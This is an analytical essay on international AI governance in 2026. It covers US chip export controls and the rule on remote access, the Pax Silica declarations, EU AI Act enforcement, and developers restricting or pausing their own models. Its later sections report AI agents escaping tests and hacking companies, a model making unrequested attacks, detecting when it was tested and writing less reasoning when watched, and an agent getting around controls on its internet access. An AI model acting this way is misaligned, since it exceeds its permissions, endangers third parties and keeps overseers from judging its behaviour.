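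Even American exporters were confused about the rules. They had needed licences to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023, but in May 2026 BIS (2026) had to issue guidance confirming that they still did. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the confusion to the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

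In December 2025, the Trump administration began asking allies to sign the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that promise to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Japan and the United States signed on 11 December, as pictured in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025), along with Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, according to *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій*, a report in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение. The missing Dutch signature was notable because no other country has an equivalent of ASML.

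The State Department said Pax Silica would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit it, and was not meant to isolate anyone. Beijing has treated it as an attempt to do so. VOA (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about the group's next declaration, opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

That next step was the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which the United States signed with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who runs the initiative, told the Financial Times that he expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

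Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text of the declaration. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. They also agree to protect the infrastructure that the AI supply chain depends on, such as ports, energy and data networks, and to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five. But the declaration contains no list of controlled items, no voting procedure and no penalties. It refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government would still make its own.

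The declaration's wording also shows how much Washington influenced it. It calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, with a footnote explaining that for some participants this simply means artificial intelligence.

### The rule on data centres abroad

The next day, the United States released a much more demanding rule that it had written alone. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which was legal as long as the chips stayed there. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

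BIS formally published the new rule on 19 November. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes it as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS announced that it would do so.

The rule on remote access works as follows, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026):

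1. A supplier of advanced chips must find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them.
2. If the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, the supplier needs a licence. This applies anywhere in the world.
3. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between connected sites.
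4. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would take about thirteen months to perform $10^{25}$ operations, roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4. A Chinese company could still rent enough to run a modest service or train a small model, but hardly enough to compete at the frontier.

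The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a data centre's owner needs American permission if the centre later starts using its chips for a restricted customer. Existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence. Compute used only to recommend products or content is exempt, subject to reporting.

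A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand for any customer, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS will weigh how well a country's government cooperates with it when deciding on licences. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

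BIS put Singapore on this list the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The United Arab Emirates had also signed, and the same rule requires a licence for chips sent there unless only pre-approved companies are involved. Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status that lets foreign factories make advanced chips for them without a licence, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. An Israeli official had welcomed the declaration as a form of "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

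Washington also wrote the rule in an unusual way. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This may not make the rule worse, but BIS has the specialists who know how the chip trade works and how companies evade controls.

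Congress has tried to make the policy harder to reverse. The House passed a bill to close the rental loophole by 369 to 22, according to Introl. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and the United States would use the foreign direct product rule if they refused. Neither act appears to have become law by the end of November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were still campaigning for tighter controls.

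### Have the controls worked?

The controls have probably slowed China down, but nobody can say by how much. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies describe a shortage of computing power as a main constraint on their progress and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". These admissions are useful because Chinese officials and state media usually describe the controls as futile. But executives who want more chips have reason to exaggerate the shortage, and Anthropic wants tighter controls.

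A rough calculation helps to compare the shortage with China's lag in AI models. Suppose the largest training runs use $g$ times as much computation each year, and China has $R$ times less computing power than the United States. If everything else is equal, China should be behind by

$$\text{lag in years}=\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have eleven times China's computing power if Washington tightened its controls. With $g$ between four and five, roughly the pace of the early 2020s, the formula gives a lag of 18 to 21 months, which fits Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead. Amodei estimates that China's actual lag is six to twelve months. The formula would predict that lag if China had between a half and a fifth of America's computing power, but Huawei's projected output is a far smaller fraction of Nvidia's.

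Chinese developers must therefore have made up much of the difference through talent, distillation and the loopholes in the controls. It is hard to say how much smuggling and remote rental contributed, and the trade figures can easily mislead. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales in 2025, although only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the chips went straight to their final destinations without entering the country. Some of those destinations may be legitimate, but the figures don't show which.

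The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-east Asia. American officials suspect it of passing chips to China, and Singapore is investigating it over possible false declarations. According to Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*, Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation despite repeated requests.

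Supporters of the controls can explain any result. They can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, or that Washington needs to close more loopholes if the models catch up. The November rule lets them make a testable prediction. If rented chips were an important reason for China's progress, its lag should grow noticeably in 2027. If it doesn't, either enforcement has failed or computing power matters less than supporters assume.

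### What they have cost

Critics often object that the controls will push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually destroy the chokepoint. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before 2022, and China still can't make the most advanced ones in quantity. It has also struggled to make high-bandwidth memory. This answer is reasonable for the next few years, but over a longer period the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a large home market that foreign competitors can't fully serve. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip in 2025 even after Washington allowed its sale, which suggests that Beijing was willing to accept a shortage to help its own suppliers.

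Third countries also bear some of the cost. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the bank CIMB estimates the November rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, which assumes a six-month disruption. Malaysia's second finance minister played down the risk, pointing out that Western companies run most of the country's large data centres.

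Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. It may also protect American cloud companies' lead over those of friendly countries, which stopping China doesn't obviously require. BIS could defend the exemption by arguing that American companies are easier to supervise. The resulting suspicion about American motives is still a problem, because the controls depend on foreign governments helping to enforce them.

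### Consent or compliance

Governments affected by the controls have had very different amounts of choice. The Netherlands and Japan had the most. The United States needed their equipment makers, negotiated with both governments before they acted, and let them write and run their own rules. But both knew that the United States could restrict exports of many of the same machines anyway, because the machines relied on American parts and technology. They probably agreed partly because they worried about China and partly because they wanted to keep control of a policy they couldn't entirely avoid. The terms were secret, so their citizens had little chance to judge the agreement.

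Countries in the Diffusion Rule's top tier were treated better than those in the middle tier, but neither group could set the terms. Most had no equivalent of ASML to bargain with. The European Union came closest to having that leverage, because restricting Poland also affected a single market that included the Netherlands. The EU complained, but the rule did not change until a new American president took office.

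The San Francisco Declaration looks more like consent, since ten governments signed it openly and could have stayed out. They agreed to a common purpose, but the text does not commit them to the rule that followed. Singapore's response suggests that it had not agreed to the details. Its ministries say they are studying the measure and exploring how Singapore companies can keep "trusted access" to American chips, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore but said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls.

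Malaysia had less room to negotiate. Its trade minister told data centres to comply two days after BIS released the rule, and the second finance minister said a week later that "we will comply" with whatever the relevant country decides. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Although Malaysia can refuse an American request to limit who invests there, it can't make the United States sell chips to the data centres those investors build.

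## The EU AI Act and rules set through market access

The European Union has few companies at the frontier of AI, but it has about 450 million consumers whom foreign companies want to reach. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for selling AI in the EU regardless of where the developer is based. The EU's influence comes from control over access to these customers, while the United States can restrict the supply of chips because its companies are essential to making them.

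European leaders hoped from the start that their AI rules would have influence abroad. In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for an AI version of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*). The GDPR had already changed how companies treated people outside Europe. By one count, 58% of popular websites offered Americans two of its main rights, to have their data deleted and to move it to another service.

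### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the Brussels effect. She argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU could spread its rules without seeking other nations' cooperation. Companies that must meet EU rules in Europe often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere (the *de facto* effect). Foreign governments may also copy the rules into their own laws (the *de jure* effect).

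*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet to set global rules through market access. Frontier AI fits some of them better than others.

To set rules through market access, a jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large that few companies can afford to leave it. The EU has one, and the leading American developers all sell there. But a developer can delay its European launch by a few months and lose much less than it would by leaving.

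Setting rules through market access also requires regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish violations. The EU has plenty of experience regulating chemicals, food and privacy, but much less regulating frontier AI.

The third condition is the political will to write strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell in laxer places too, so only the strictest regulator has this kind of influence. The EU clearly meets this condition compared with the United States, which has no federal equivalent of the AI Act.

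The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move to another country, such as consumers rather than investors' money. A developer can't escape the AI Act by moving its laboratory, because the Act applies to whatever it sells in Europe. The EU has less control over what happens in a foreign laboratory before a model goes on sale.

Bradford says the last condition does the most work in her theory. Companies must find it costly or impossible to split their products by market. A merger between two global companies, for example, can't go ahead in one country and not in another. Siegmann and Anderljung treat the choice as a comparison of costs, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose a developer has already decided to sell in the EU. Let $D$ be the cost of making and maintaining a separate version for everyone else, $R$ the revenue it would lose elsewhere by offering only the EU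 version, and $V$ the extra cost of running that version there. The EU version goes worldwide if

$$D > R + V.$$

The AI Act's rules about how a model is trained should spread beyond the EU more easily than its rules about what appears on a screen. Two examples with invented figures show why. EU copyright law lets authors opt out of having their work used to train AI. If training a second model on the excluded works for the rest of the world would cost €300 million, and selling the EU model everywhere would cost €50 million in lost revenue and other expenses, the developer would train only one model. But if showing a chatbot warning only to Europeans would cost €1 million in programming, and showing it to everyone would drive away €3 million in business, the developer would show it only to Europeans.

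### What the Act asks of developers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it for regulators and those companies, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

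Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because the EU considers these models may pose "systemic risk". They must address the risk of large-scale harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They must also report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, roughly the amount used for GPT-4. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold. It will probably need to, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

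The Act states these duties in general terms, so 13 independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to explain how developers can meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral among those that signed all three chapters.

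Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, the EU's suggested way of complying with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the initial list of signatories. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. So Meta still has to comply with the Act to keep selling its models in Europe.

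### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

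The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 other companies to explain why they had not published summaries of their training material or joined informal talks about compliance. The duty to publish these summaries had already applied to new models for a year, which suggests that many companies didn't take it very seriously before the Commission could fine them.

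In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, including the American company Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

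Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, according to the Italian outlet Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The companies may challenge this interpretation in court.

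The dispute shows a weakness in setting rules through market access. The EU's power over a foreign developer depends on what the developer sells in Europe, but a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone sells it. If the lawyers are right, a developer could avoid the Act by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.

### Delays and American pressure

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Most will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It did not delay enforcement against developers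 of general-purpose models.

American pressure has focused on other EU laws. In July 2026 members of Congress urged President Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They wanted him to use Section 301 of American trade law, which can lead to tariffs. That month the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Four months later he apparently had not formally opened it, since the Townhall opinion column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to.

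The tariff threats may have worked anyway. The Financial Times reported that they had influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months, according to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, a Romanian summary. One European official said Brussels avoided needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that political pressure kept it from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true if the Commission still opens cases but pursues them more cautiously. The Omnibus is difficult to blame on Washington, because many European companies had asked for a delay.

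### Has the Act changed AI elsewhere?

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the Act would probably change products and laws outside Europe. They based this forecast on the Commission's 2021 draft, two years before the Act was adopted, so it is a useful test of the theory.

They were most confident about high-risk uses, including medical devices and some software for managing workers. The Omnibus delay means nobody can check this properly until about 2028. They also thought developers would probably follow EU rules worldwide for some general-purpose models, especially if compliance required changes to training. They correctly anticipated that the final Act might cover such models, although the draft had no specific rules for them.

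Some evidence suggests that the EU's rules affect these models worldwide. Several of the leading American developers have signed the Code's safety chapter, and they usually serve the same underlying model everywhere, so a developer that finds a serious danger while preparing for the EU has good reason to fix it for all its customers. People in any country can also read the summaries of training material that developers publish for Europeans. But several of these developers had their own safety policies before the Code existed, so it is hard to know what they would have done without it.

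Developers have also kept products out of Europe. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported in October that new AI assistants from Apple, Meta and OpenAI were available in the United States but largely unavailable in the EU. Apple withheld its new Siri from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU but not in Britain, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple did not give its exact reasons. It has also altered a product for one region, changing its app-tracking controls in Europe under agreements with competition authorities there.

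The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation where Anderljung was head of policy when he made the forecast, has measured such delays. It examined 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*, a Croatian report on the study, gives these results for releases by companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic:

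| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | at least 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | 26% | 15% |

Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release. Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, and the researchers expect any effect of the AI Act to show only in the coming years. Britain has similar data protection rules, so they attribute the EU's higher figure to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to AI.

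These results are stronger evidence against the theory than against the Act. About nine in ten models reached Europe without a recorded delay, so developers still want to sell there. But a company that provides AI over the internet can easily choose which countries get it and when. In Siegmann and Anderljung's model, companies decide whether to stay in the EU and then whether to sell the EU version elsewhere. The model doesn't include launching later in Europe as a separate option, although doing so lets a developer keep most of its European business without changing anything for customers elsewhere.

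The evidence on foreign laws is also mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" uses and requires labels on some AI-generated content. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that also sorts AI by risk and bans some uses. Both resemble the EU's approach, but Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether a country copied the EU or responded to the same problem. They correctly doubted that the US federal government would follow the EU, though they thought California might.

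A copied law can also have little effect. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 law on liability for defective products, though that law led to few significant lawsuits even in the EU. To show that the AI Act has changed AI elsewhere, someone would need to find developers doing something for customers in Brazil or South Korea that they would not have done without the Act. So far there is little evidence of that.

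### Can a regulator without frontier laboratories write good rules?

Critics can point to mistakes in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. It required training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which is practically impossible for a large dataset. Microsoft, Google and Facebook told the Commission that this was unnecessary in some cases and impossible in others. The proposal also had no specific rules for the general-purpose models that now cause the most concern. A regulator that works with frontier models every day might have noticed both problems sooner.

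The EU also has few people to check what developers tell it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate. But the signatories of an open letter complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Until it does, the EU may have to rely on a developer's word about whether a model is safe, despite its strong legal powers.

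The main argument for the EU setting the rules is its independence from developers. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that companies' claims about the dangers of AI could be part of their marketing, but that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous. A developer with a rival a few months behind would find that advice hard to follow. The EU is not entirely neutral, since it wants Mistral and other European companies to succeed, but it has less to lose from strict rules than a country whose economy depends on frontier AI.

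The EU's lawmaking process also gave it chances to correct mistakes. In early 2022 the French government, then chairing talks among member states, proposed that data need only be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The final Act added rules for general-purpose models. The elected European Parliament and member states' governments both had to approve the Act, so people with very different interests could object. The Code was produced less democratically. If Kaplan is right that it goes beyond the Act, unelected experts have extended a law passed by elected politicians.

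The competence objection is probably stronger against enforcement than against the Act itself. Legislators can decide that developers should test whether a frontier model can help people make biological weapons without having trained such a model themselves. But someone has to judge whether the developer tested it properly, and 36 people will struggle to do that for every model above the threshold.

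### People without a vote

The EU mostly claims to act for Europeans. Virkkunen said the Act protects "the public interest" and spreads the benefits of AI across "our society", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Bradford writes that the EU's influence abroad was long a largely unintended result of rules it made to unite its own market. The EU later came to value that influence, partly because it puts foreign companies under the same rules as European ones.

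American critics see EU tech regulation as protectionist. A Townhall columnist quotes France's Europe minister describing a large Google fine as "a new revenue stream". Bradford disputed the charge of protectionism in 2021, arguing that the EU's competition cases had mostly benefited other American companies, often the ones that had complained. Her argument doesn't settle whether the AI Act favours European developers, but the Act applies to Mistral as well as OpenAI.

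About 95% of the world's population lives outside the EU and had no vote on the Act. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticizes EU rules for spreading through market access without democratic participation by the people affected or regard for local conditions. Its evidence concerns data protection, but the criticism applies equally to AI. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that foreign governments and companies participate more in the EU's legislative process. That might improve the rules, but foreigners still couldn't vote the legislators out.

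Bradford calls the Brussels effect unilateral but not coercive, because companies follow EU rules to keep their customers. That description seems fair for a large developer, which can refuse the terms and leave, though it would lose a large market. Someone in Kenya who uses a model changed to comply with EU rules has no such choice. But without those rules, the developer would usually decide alone, and Kenyans have no vote in that decision either. Kenya's government can still pass its own AI law, but the country's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer that disliked the law could leave more easily.

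## Developers that slow down or restrict their own models

AI developers can also try to lead by example. A developer might postpone training a model, refuse to release it, or give it only to selected customers. This slows AI development overall only if the developer's rivals follow or are too far behind to take advantage.

### Early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a last-minute race in which nobody had time to be careful. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough, and responsible enough, to deserve its help. Eight years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, though both say that extremely powerful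 AI is near.

Anthropic pledged to pause development of its own models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained this pledge and sorted models into safety levels, much as American laboratories sort dangerous germs. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes how this worked in early 2025. A model at level 2 might give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic had to protect a level 3 model better against theft and block its dangerous answers. If it couldn't do this immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

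In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, ordered more tests, even though he was about to close a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion and competitors were preparing their own models. He called the decision painful. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

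The policy also influenced other companies. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that rivals adopted similar policies within months. This is some of the best evidence for his "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread by example. But following a written policy is easy until it requires a company to give something up.

OpenAI and Anthropic both later made their promises easier to escape. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

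Anthropic's condition makes some sense, because a developer that is level with its rivals can't slow frontier development much by stopping alone. But if every developer adopted the same condition and all were within a few weeks of each other, none would have to stop, however dangerous their models became.

### Who could use Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

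On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the full cyber capabilities and planned to widen access through its own programme.

Each company therefore chose who could use its most powerful tools for cyber defence. Among allied governments, Britain had access to Astra for testing, and its AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. These results were valuable to a government, but permission to test a model doesn't include permission to use it to defend hospitals and power stations,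 and OpenAI had no general duty to offer either to every ally.

These restrictions probably reduced the risk of attacks, but they also affected people who had no part in the decision. A bank outside the selected group had to wait for protection, while a competitor inside it could start repairing its systems. An allied government that wanted access had to ask a foreign company, much as a government that wants advanced chips has to ask Washington. A developer that restricts its own model can therefore end up setting the terms on which others get access.

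Holding back a release also slows AI development less than it may seem to. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, but its researchers could use the model and learn from it without a public release. Such a delay gives defenders time, while the developer can keep building the next model.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after finding serious problems. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In August, after Astra proved extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th.

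Rodriguez calls this decision expensive and admirable, but she is much more critical of what followed. Outside testers found that about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in a test was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but it didn't commit the company to waiting until outsiders were satisfied.

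In September OpenAI paused again after an agent got around the controls on its internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Halting a planned release is stronger evidence of restraint than a two-week pause, since customers and investors notice a missing product.

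Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model also broke into another company during a test. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. These developers claim to know best how to build AI safely. Their failures make a slowdown look more sensible, but also make it harder to trust them to decide when it should end.

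### The September essay and the White House accord

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, after two developments convinced him that AI was moving too fast. AI was doing more and more of the work of building new AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

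He had opposed a pause in 2023 because he didn't think anyone could have used the time well. Models at the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. According to NDTV Profit, he would use the time to improve day-to-day operations, do alignment research, study what happens inside models, and develop better tests.

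Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises.
2. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to detect cheating.

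Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. It couldn't carry out the other steps alone, and even an agreement among American developers might break competition law, which normally forbids rivals from coordinating how fast they release new products. Amodei suggested that governments grant narrow exemptions for safety.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

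This was a quick success for leadership by example, at least on paper. Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi argues that the developers have not given them the full access they promised, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. With limited access, evaluators may still catch a careless company but will find it harder to catch one that is hiding something.

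The endorsements did little to slow the release of new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. This didn't break a promise, because he had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, but it suggests that executives could endorse the idea without changing their plans much.

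Political leaders were less friendly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Chinese suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible so that they could slow down without falling behind, and he supported tighter chip controls to maintain that lead.

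On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. The accord brought in companies that had not volunteered to admit evaluators. But signing was voluntary, nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it doesn't require any company to slow down.

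### The proposals of 30 November

Two months later Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord. Their essays mix things the companies had already done with promises and with requests to others, so it helps to separate them:

| | Already done | Promised | Asked of others |
|---|---|---|---|
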